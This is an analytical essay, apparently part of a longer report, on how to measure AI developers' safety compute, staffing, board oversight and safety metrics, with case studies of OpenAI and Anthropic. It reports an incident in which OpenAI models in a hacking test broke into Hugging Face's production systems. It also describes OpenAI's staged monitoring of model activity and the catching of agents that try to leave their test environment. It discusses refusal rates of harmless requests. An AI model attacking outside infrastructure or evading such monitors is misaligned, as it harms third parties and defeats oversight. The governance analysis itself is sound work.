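Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI was renting a cluster of servers from Microsoft with the power of about 350,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and that ChatGPT was using about 290,000 of them. That left 60,000, or 17 per cent, for everything else. A fifth of the cluster would have been 70,000 chips, so giving that much to safety would have meant taking some from ChatGPT's users, even if OpenAI had stopped all other work there. OpenAI may have had research machines elsewhere.

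A manager who moves chips from customers to safety research can estimate the lost revenue fairly well because customers pay for what the chips produce. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI had revenue of $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent $4 billion on the compute for running its models. But the manager can only guess at the cost of an accident that the research might prevent.

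Two teams of 25 people could have very different resources, because researchers now also use compute in their everyday work. ITPro reported that some OpenAI researchers use $7,000 worth of AI tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that companies count to measure AI use). That comes to about $1.6 million per person over 230 working days.

### What a single percentage leaves out

Safety compute is the computing power a company uses for safety research, testing and monitoring. Its share of the total is simple to write down:

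Safety share = safety compute ÷ total compute over the same period

Both the amount of resources counted as safety work and the total it is compared with are open to dispute. Some safety work also improves the product. For example, training a model to follow instructions more closely makes it less likely to do damage and more appealing to customers. The analyst can ask whether the company would have done such work for commercial reasons alone and, if so, report it on a separate line.

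Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute in a year, 400 for research and training and 600 for serving customers. The 400 units include 10 for safety research, 15 for testing before release, 25 for monitoring, and 50 for training that makes models both safer and more useful. Two years earlier, the company had secured only 250 units of compute.

| What counts as safety | Share of all compute (1,000) | Share of research and training (400) | Share of compute secured two years ago (250) |
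|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only (10) | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Plus testing before release (25) | 2.5% | 6.3% | 10% |
| Plus monitoring (50) | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Plus training that also improves the product (100) | 10% | 25% | 40% |

The company could publish any of these twelve figures without lying. It could also raise its published share from one year to the next by changing the definition, so an analyst should recalculate every year's figure using the same definition.

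The compute a safety team is promised, allocated and actually uses can all differ, and only usage logs show what it used. A team may use less than its allocation because it lacks engineers or the chips arrive late, and it may use more by borrowing capacity that others leave idle. Timing also matters, because some experiments need thousands of chips at once and can't be done with a few chips running for years.

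### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The 20% is therefore a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and does not grow with later purchases.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by then. The promise would amount to 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. If its total compute was 100 units in the first year and grew 2.5-fold each year, those 5 units would fall from 5 per cent of the total to 0.3 per cent by the fourth year.

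OpenAI may not have meant to spread the promised compute evenly over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody had told its members how to calculate the amount. The promise could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

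| Year | Total compute | 5 units a year | 1 unit a year, then 17 | 20 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 250 | 2% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 3 | 625 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 1,562.5 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Many people thought OpenAI had promised much more. The South China Morning Post reported in a headline that the work would take up a fifth of OpenAI's compute. With the growth assumed here, a fifth of all compute over four years would be about 508 units, roughly 25 times the 20 units OpenAI promised under the narrower readings.

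#### What people said in 2024

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that its compute had never come close to 20 per cent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. The sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

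The sources were anonymous, but they agreed with one another and with Leike, and most had something to lose by talking. Their accounts are good evidence that the team wanted more compute than it got, but weaker evidence that OpenAI was behind on its promise. If the compute was to be spread evenly over the years, a team receiving 5 units a year would have been on schedule but still far below 20 per cent. Kahn's sources gave no figure for how much the team received.

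They also did not say how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests. If it turned down 80 per cent of all flex requests and 85 per cent of Superalignment's, compute was short for everyone. If it turned down only 30 per cent of other teams' requests, an analyst would want to know why it refused Superalignment so much more often.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a director to fire Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he never returned to work after the revolt. If the trouble did get worse then, the team might have lost compute because it had lost its strongest advocate, even if the executives' view of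 safety had not changed.

In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to give 20 per cent of "its computing resources" to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was giving. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), left out the commitment's words "secured to date". OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 per cent of its secured compute to AI safety over several years, that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, and that it was upholding it. That part of the reply gave no figure for compute allocated or used. Altman's post on the subject, which NDTV reproduced, promised "at least 20% of the computing resources" and also left out "secured".

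OpenAI was partly right about its promise. Its 2023 announcement said it expected many teams to contribute, so compute for other teams could count. But the stated purpose was to solve alignment for superintelligent AI, which means making such systems do what people intend, so work to stop today's chatbot from giving offensive answers wouldn't obviously qualify.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the narrowest reading of its commitment even if it had done little until now. To check its progress, the analyst would need the base figure from July 2023 and a running total of the chip-hours spent on superintelligence alignment since then.

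### The price of wider monitoring

OpenAI published another figure of 20 per cent in August 2026, with a different numerator and denominator. After the Hugging Face incident, it extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI's post of 18 August 2026, estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored (the computation a model performs when it produces text or takes actions). OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published later that month, describes the monitoring but doesn't give the compute it requires.

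The company's total bill depends on how much of its compute it monitors:

Extra compute as a share of the total = monitored share × 20%

The monitoring adds 2 per cent to OpenAI's total compute if monitored inference makes up 10 per cent of that total, and 8 per cent if it makes up 40 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not disclose that share. A spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers.

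OpenAI limits the compute used for monitoring by doing it in stages. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more. OpenAI says the total varies a good deal between types of work, so the 20 per cent figure can't be used to estimate the monitoring compute for any particular run.

Monitoring has a clearer cost than most safeguards. At the average rate, monitoring a test that uses $1 million of inference compute would cost about $200,000. Someone could have seen a similar estimate before July and decided whether the protection was worth the money.

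#### Who could have approved it earlier

The August post doesn't name the person who chose which runs to monitor either, and OpenAI describes the earlier coverage in two ways. According to the post, monitoring had focused on internal use of OpenAI's best models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs. According to the technical report, it had focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". A dated list of the monitored runs would resolve the difference.

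OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence under the company's Preparedness Framework, could presumably have recommended wider monitoring, but whoever controlled research compute would have had to provide the chips. According to Kahn's sources, senior research and technology executives controlled that compute in 2024. The analyst would need to find out who controlled it in the spring of 2026.

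The company knew by then that this kind of monitoring was promising. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published seven months before the incident, says that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be "far more effective" than monitoring only its actions and outputs. That doesn't show that anyone had proposed monitoring hacking tests this way, or had worked out the cost.

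The records might show that nobody asked for wider monitoring, that leaders refused it because of the cost, that they refused it for another reason, such as too many false alarms, or that they approved it but the engineers hadn't finished it. A refusal over cost would most clearly support an explanation based on incentives. If nobody asked, the analyst could check whether earlier refusals had discouraged people from asking.

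OpenAI required the wider monitoring within a month of discovering the break-in, which suggests that it had the resources to do so sooner. But an earlier version might have had an overhead of more than 20 per cent. That figure also excludes the research time lost in the two-week training pause, which OpenAI used partly to expand the monitoring.

The order in which OpenAI moved research jobs during the recovery is also evidence of its priorities, and no percentage would capture it. OpenAI had to move its research to more secure systems one job at a time, and many jobs were still waiting in August. It said it was moving safety and alignment work first. For researchers who can't run anything until their turn comes, being moved early may matter more than a larger allocation. Job logs would show whether OpenAI kept to that order.

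### Staff and their authority

Headcount is the easiest staffing figure to obtain, but it can be the most misleading. Suppose a company has 60 safety staff and releases six models a year, or ten people per release. Two years later it has 80 safety staff and releases 16 a year, so the team has grown by a third but each release gets only five people. Safety can fall behind this way at a fast-growing company without an order like BP's to cut costs by 25 per cent.

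Vacancies further reduce the real number of staff. If 4 of a team's 20 posts stay empty for six months, the team loses 10 per cent of its planned working time that year. When a team's head leaves, the analyst should count the days until a permanent successor starts, because an interim head may be reluctant to begin long projects or argue over compute.

Turnover is the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average headcount. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several people who had left OpenAI's safety and alignment work by August 2026, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team. But Fortune (2026) describes departures across the company in the same months, including the heads of the Sora video app, the science division and enterprise sales. Before treating the safety departures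 as a sign of trouble, an analyst would compare turnover among safety staff with turnover among people of similar seniority elsewhere in the company. Rates for small groups can change a lot with a single departure, since one resignation among ten senior people changes the rate by ten percentage points.

Counting safety staff by team is unreliable. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October, and Mission Alignment, which had existed for 16 months, in February 2026. It reassigned the remaining Superalignment members to other work. A record of what each person worked on before and after their team was dissolved would be more useful, since some may have continued the same research under another manager and others may have moved to products.

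#### The departure of OpenAI's head of safety

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 and held the post since 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which draws on reporting by *Wired*, describes a reorganisation that put Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, in charge of the safety teams as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

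Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence", that release cycles had become much shorter, and that safety had become harder to coordinate. In a statement, he said safety work should shape decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. These are reasons for the reorganisation, but neither PYMNTS nor The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes Heidecke on why he left. *Wired* reported his departure on 10 July, the day before the models broke into Hugging Face's production systems, so the break-in can't have been the reason. The published accounts give no basis for guessing at another reason.

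Chen argues that under the new structure, safety staff inside research can influence a model while researchers are still designing it, when changes are easier to make. According to The Next Web, critics answer that a safety team reporting to research leaders has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both effects could occur at once. A single vice president can now move compute between research and safety projects, in either direction, without negotiating with another department.

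An analyst can compare decisions from before and after July in cases where safety staff asked for more compute, more time or a change to a model, and someone in research objected. The records should show who decided, how long it took, and whether the safety staff could appeal to anyone outside research. A drop in disputes could mean that managers were fixing problems early, or that people were objecting less because they expected to lose.

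### Whether more spending buys more safety

Compute, staff and money are inputs, and a company could devote a lot of all three to safety without becoming safer. The Texas City refinery spent more on maintenance than comparable ones while its equipment decayed. An AI developer's safety spending may likewise rise after an incident because the developer is paying for repairs. OpenAI had to rebuild compromised systems in July 2026, and an accountant could reasonably record that work as security spending.

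A small team may also do better work than a large one. Superalignment had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, but in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said that a shortage of compute had still held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Cheap safeguards can also be very effective. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reran its hacking test with the written instructions and surrounding software that its models have when customers use them. In some cases, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Written instructions cost almost nothing compared with monitoring. However, the experiments were preliminary and used a measure that OpenAI designed after the incident. Such safeguards may also be unsuitable for tests of a model's full hacking ability, which is why OpenAI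 had left its product safeguards off in the original test.

To answer the objection, the analyst needs to know what the company got for its resources. Several output measures would help:

- the share of planted failures that monitors catch when testers hide examples of dangerous behaviour among ordinary records, together with the number of false alarms;
- the time from a model's first dangerous action to the moment when staff stop it;
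- the share of tool-using runs that the monitors cover;
- the share of serious flaws that the company's own testers find before release, compared with those that users or outsiders find afterwards;
- the number of safety research results that the company builds into its next models.

A team's small size is no cause for concern if it does well on these measures. More chips may not help a large team that does badly until the company finds out what is wrong. Compute, staff and budget figures are still useful as a warning, because a company can halve a research budget today and see no change in its test results until the next generation of models.

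The list of refused requests connects inputs to outputs better than any total. For each refusal, the analyst can find out what the experiment would have tested, what it would have cost, which project got the chips instead, and whether anyone ran it later. If the experiments that were run later found nothing important, the refusals probably did little harm. If one uncovered a flaw that had been present all along, the analyst knows what the developer missed by refusing the request and who made that decision.

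## How to examine what the board knows and can stop

A company's directors can reverse an executive's refusal to fund a safety experiment, but only if they hear about it. An analyst can ask what information reaches the directors, which of them can interpret it, what they can legally stop, and what they would lose by stopping it.

### Which records to ask for

The simplest way to learn what reaches directors is to follow one warning upwards. Suppose a tester writes that a model gave useful help with four of the ten steps in making a pathogen, and that the filter meant to block such help failed in 3 of 20 attempts. In the department's monthly report, this becomes "some remaining biosecurity risk". In the papers directors receive before a board meeting, it becomes a yellow square. Nobody has lied, but directors could not tell from the square that the filter failed 15 per cent of the time. BP's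 directors depended on reports that staff had condensed in a similar way. The analyst needs all three versions, with their dates and the names of the people who edited them. It also helps to know whether the head of safety can speak to directors without the chief executive in the room.

Minutes are less reliable than board papers because company lawyers keep them short, and they may omit a subject that directors discussed for an hour. Courts still sometimes draw conclusions from such gaps. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, partly because the minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. Delaware law, which applies to Anthropic and to OpenAI's commercial company, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most critical to their company.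 It also lets shareholders with a proper purpose ask for minutes and board papers.

The analyst would start with the directors' biographies, to judge whether they can interpret what they read. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the company's six directors on 7 October: Dario and Daniela Amodei; the investor Yasmin Razavi; Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Only Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made his career in AI research, so the director best able to explain a hard-to-interpret test result is the person whose decision the board is supposed to be checking. Outside experts could fill the gap, so the analyst would check each committee's charter, which sets out its duties and powers, to see whether directors can hire their own.

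The company's charter, share-class terms and shareholder agreements show what directors can legally stop. If releases need the board's approval, even a badly informed board is protected because no release can go ahead until the directors agree, whereas a veto works only if they learn of the plan in time. Replacing the chief executive may take so long that the model is already on sale by then.

To find out what directors would lose by refusing a proposal, the analyst needs their shareholdings, their fees and the rules for removing or reappointing them. A list of every proposal that the directors rejected, delayed or changed is also useful, and should include what happened to the director who pressed for each decision. An empty list could mean that the board approves everything, or that executives withdraw whatever they expect the board to reject. The analyst could tell which by checking for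 drafts of withdrawn proposals.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors used the strongest power a board has when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business at the time, so its directors did not need any shareholder's consent. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors before Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

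Accounts of why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the board acted partly over safety concerns. A review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, but OpenAI's new board commissioned that review and published only a summary. Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal and so had a reason to defend it, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

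These accounts overlap, because a loss of trust can itself be a safety problem. Directors who don't believe the chief executive's reports can't judge whether the safety checks work. An analyst could still separate the explanations by looking at the documents from that autumn. The directors probably wrote about a particular model if they thought it was dangerous, and they should have examples of statements that didn't match the facts if they thought Altman was unreliable.

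The directors lost because they could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make employees stay. According to Fortune, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter.

Employees had money at stake, since the dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may also have trusted Altman, resented the board for refusing to explain its decision, or not wanted to stay behind if their colleagues left. Any of these motives would have led them to sign the letter, so it is poor evidence of any particular one.

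The board may have lost partly because of how it acted, so its defeat does not show that a board will always lose when money is at stake. WilmerHale also found that the directors acted hastily, did not warn important stakeholders, and did not expect to destabilise the company. A board with a written explanation and a successor whom the staff respected might have prevailed. An analyst can therefore ask any AI developer for its succession plan, and whether its directors know which staff, investors and suppliers the company could not run without.

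### Anthropic's five classes of shares

OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023, so they threatened to leave. At Anthropic, employees can vote on some questions of control. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
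| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

#### The founders' vote

General shareholder votes elect three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Class F share carries enough votes to decide those elections. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the share. If they can't, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. Any four of the seven founders can therefore control the outcome, but Dario Amodei can't do so alone.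 The Class F share lapses if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days.

Business partners have very little voting influence. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent, all in Class N. These partners also have rights under their supply and financing contracts, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw money. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company, so an analyst would look for letters in which a supplier mentioned them during a dispute.

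#### The Trust's majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. It has up to five trustees who, according to Anthropic, hold no shares in the company and receive pay only for their time. In October 2026 it had four: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees may need independent technical advice, as the directors do.

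The trustees choose their own successors after notifying a board committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. A trustee who opposed the others could lose the seat within a year. The analyst would want the record of every reappointment, including who voted against it.

The Trust's right to elect four directors gives it a majority of the board only if it fills all four seats. When loops described the structure in early October, one of those seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, Amodei could therefore have won a vote against all three of the Trust's directors if the other three sided with him. The Trust had the power to fill the vacancy, so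 the delay may have been an oversight, or the trustees may have had trouble finding the right person.

According to Zinner, one of the four seats requires an additional approval. The analyst should find out who gives that approval, because if the founders do, the Trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

Even a full set of directors might not decide on releases. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), the German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the Trust as able to block important decisions. The filing, published four days later, gives the Trust a more limited role and, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, expressly denies it authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees can advise, and the charter in force before the listing entitled them to advance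 notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If they object to a release, their main options are to persuade or replace the directors.

The directors supervise the chief executive, so they could presumably order him to hold back a model. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. An analyst would ask for Anthropic's internal rules on who approves a release, and for the board papers from before each major launch.

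#### Who can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. On this reading, the founders can't overrule it with the Class F share alone, and public shareholders can't overrule it either.

Earlier descriptions were vaguer. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its original account from 2023, said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. loops found no provision for this in the charter in force before the listing. That charter let shareholders convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed. loops inferred that any way to dismantle the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

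An analyst would take the exact conditions from the new charter and the trust agreement, because small differences in wording can decide the result. Suppose an override needs two thirds of employees' votes, and 5,000 employees have one vote each. If 3,000 vote and 2,100 of them are in favour, the override passes if the threshold applies to votes cast (70 per cent) but fails if it applies to all possible votes (42 per cent). The analyst also needs to know whether employees can only reverse one decision or can end the Trust's power altogether.

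The Class E shares pay nothing, but many employees also own ordinary shares. Suppose the Trust's directors dismissed Amodei for insisting on a risky release. Many of the people who could overrule the Trust would lose money if the share price fell. OpenAI's employees had a similar financial interest in 2023, but they had no such power and threatened to leave instead.

The same employees may know the most about the danger. Researchers who had seen alarming test results could refuse to support the founders, and the Trust would then prevail. An employee vote could protect a safety decision or undo one, depending on what employees believe, how freely they can speak, and, perhaps heavily, on whether the ballot is secret.

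If the Class F share lapses because too few founders remain, the Trust will still elect most of the board, and no group will automatically hold a majority of the general vote. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. An analyst would check whether employees would keep their votes after that change and who, if anyone, could then overrule the trustees.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

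In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit that controls it became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed on several conditions not to oppose the reorganisation.

- The Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company.
- On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
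- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can require stronger safety measures. It can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the commercial company but may attend its board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board.

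The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2026, about a month before the year ran out, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Both can understand a technical report without Altman's explanation.

Most of these conditions are stronger than anything in Anthropic's published structure. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's even when the subject is safety. OpenAI's stricter duty may matter less in practice, since a director who wants to release a model can argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to pursue its mission. To see how directors apply the duty, an analyst would look for the reasons they recorded for their decisions about expensive safety measures.

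The committee's power over releases is a veto. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release. If the committee hears nothing, the release goes ahead. The most useful records are therefore those that show when the committee received each set of test results relative to the launch date.

A power to stop releases would also have been little use before the break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in mostly involved a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The committee might have been able to use its wider power to require safety measures for the test, if anyone had told its members about the warnings in May and June. Its papers from that time would show whether anyone did.

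Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they may be reluctant to overrule decisions they helped to make. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that under such an arrangement "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thinks the settlement protects the nonprofit's role better than earlier proposals, which would have limited it mainly to handing out grants.

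The Foundation has a large financial stake in OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year. A 1 per cent fall in the value of the shares alone would cost it $1.4 billion, or 34 times as much as those grants. The directors don't own this stake, but those who want the Foundation to cure diseases have a reason to care about the share price and to fear an accident that would destroy most of the stake's value.

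The attorneys general can enforce the conditions from outside, and unlike investors and employees, they gain nothing from a rising share price. But they depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them, so an analyst would compare the reports OpenAI sent them with the papers its safety committee received in the same months.

### Companies whose founders control the votes

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, the founders' voting control extends to the election of the whole board. Meta and Alphabet give their founders shares with ten votes each, while the public can buy shares with one. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of all voting shares, and only the founder has the ten-vote kind, then

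Founder's share of the votes = 10*s* ÷ (10*s* + 1 − *s*)

A founder needs only a little over 9 per cent of the shares for a majority of the votes, and 13 per cent gives about 60 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with less than 15 per cent of the shares, but his control would shrink if he sold enough of them. Anthropic's Class F share does not tie control to stock ownership in this way. Lichtenberg notes that the founders would keep their say even after giving away 98 per cent of their stock.

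Zuckerberg is also Meta's chairman and chief executive. Its directors could legally refuse to approve a release, but he could replace them. Elon Musk has the same combination of voting control and executive power at SpaceX. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes but don't run the company day to day. They could overrule or dismiss Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, so an analyst would examine what they know about safety decisions and who tells them.

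### Whether founder control protects safety

People familiar with Anthropic's plans told Weinberg and Pau that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. A founder who can't be outvoted can accept a bad quarter to allow longer testing. Without such protection, investors unhappy about a costly delay could elect new directors, who could replace the chief executive.

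The same votes protect a founder who is wrong. Suppose a group of pension funds proposes an outside audit of a company's safety tests, and the founder, who holds 60 per cent of the votes, opposes it. The proposal fails with 22 per cent of all votes, even though 55 per cent of the votes the founder does not hold supported it (22 ÷ 40). An analyst should recalculate every shareholder vote on safety without the founder's votes, because the official result mostly reflects the founder's opinion.

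Investors have been willing to accept founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused these returns, since strong founders may choose this structure because investors already want their shares. Shareholder returns are also weak evidence about harm to other people.

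Giving the power to independent guardians instead creates a similar difficulty. A critic named Fried told Fortune that the independent board Unilever accepted when it bought the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's could do what it liked "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever", and that Unilever couldn't easily remove its members. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors. A safety body is partly meant to be hard to remove, but that would also protect trustees who misjudged a risk. The employees' role in overruling the trustees may be a reasonable compromise, if employees are willing to vote against their financial interests as shareholders.

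Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026 is weak evidence that founder control protects safety, because the share price rose after the announcement and the founders faced no visible shareholder revolt. A delay that most outside shareholders voted against would be a better test. A comparable test of the opposite view would be a safety measure that most outside shareholders wanted and the founders voted down.

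## Whether safety metrics reward visible safety over catastrophic-risk safety

Directors and executives learn most of what they know about safety from a handful of figures. If those figures cover only frequent, limited harms, a diligent board can read all of them and still miss the risk of a catastrophe, as BP's board did with injury rates. An AI developer could make the same mistake with different figures.

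Visible safety is protection against the frequent harms that users, customers and journalists notice, such as a model giving an offensive answer or making up a court case. Catastrophic-risk safety is protection against rare failures that do very large harm, such as a developer losing control of a model or a model helping someone build a weapon that kills thousands. They correspond to personal safety and process safety on an oil rig.

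### Why visible harms bring quicker credit

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million harmless requests a day and wrongly refuses 0.5 per cent of them, or 50,000. An engineer cuts the rate to 0.4 per cent. The next day the chatbot wrongly refuses 10,000 fewer requests, complaints fall within the week, and her manager can see that her work caused the improvement.

Another engineer halves the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. This raises the chance of five years without one only from 90 to 95 per cent, so five quiet years are almost as likely without his work as with it. It would take about 300 quiet years to show from the accident record alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk was below 1 per cent a year. He therefore has no measurable result to show, though his work may have been worth far more than hers.

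The comparison with oil is imperfect. A hard hat doesn't stop a pipe from corroding, but the training that stops a model from writing racist jokes may also help it refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. A program that monitors agents for leaks of customer data might also catch an agent trying to leave its test environment. An analyst also shouldn't treat work on visible harms as a distraction, because a false medical answer can kill someone and small harms add up over millions of users.

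The AI case may be worse in one respect, because improving some visible measures can weaken a safeguard, whereas adding handrails doesn't weaken pipes. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard tests that score each model. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A manager whose bonus depends on fewer complaints about refusals might therefore loosen the protection against dangerous requests. This is only a pattern across models, so the analyst would have to test whether cutting refusals at a particular company let more dangerous requests through.

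### Listing the measures and what follows from them

The analyst collects every safety measure that reaches executives, directors or customers, or that affects a bonus. Likely sources include dashboards, board papers, bonus formulas, launch announcements and sales presentations. For each measure, the analyst records which kind of harm it tracks, whether it is a leading or lagging indicator, and what happened the last time it got worse. This record is more useful than asking managers which measures matter, because they will say that all of them do.

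The table shows the result for an invented company. A release gate is a check that a model must pass before the company trains it further, uses it internally or sells it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't.

| Measure | Kind of safety | Leads or lags | What happened last time it got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | Visible | Lags | The head of product lost part of a bonus |
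| False answers reported by users | Visible | Lags | Executives discussed it weekly until it improved |
| Customer complaints | Visible | Lags | The head of sales lost part of a bonus |
| Offensive answers in the press | Visible | Lags | The chief executive apologised the same day |
| Scores on public safety benchmarks | Depends on the benchmark | Leads | The launch announcement left them out |
| Overdue fixes from safety reviews | Catastrophic-risk | Leads | The safety team sent a reminder |
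| Monitored share of internal model use | Catastrophic-risk | Leads | Nothing |
| Time from warning sign to response | Catastrophic-risk | Leads | Nothing |
| Release gates waived | Catastrophic-risk | Leads | Directors read about it at the end of the year |
| Near misses investigated | Catastrophic-risk | Leads | Nothing |

When any of this company's four visible safety measures got worse, somebody lost money or time or was embarrassed. Nothing like that happened when its five catastrophic-risk measures got worse. An ambitious manager would therefore have reason to work on the visible measures, even though the company could truthfully tell its board that it has more measures of catastrophic risk.

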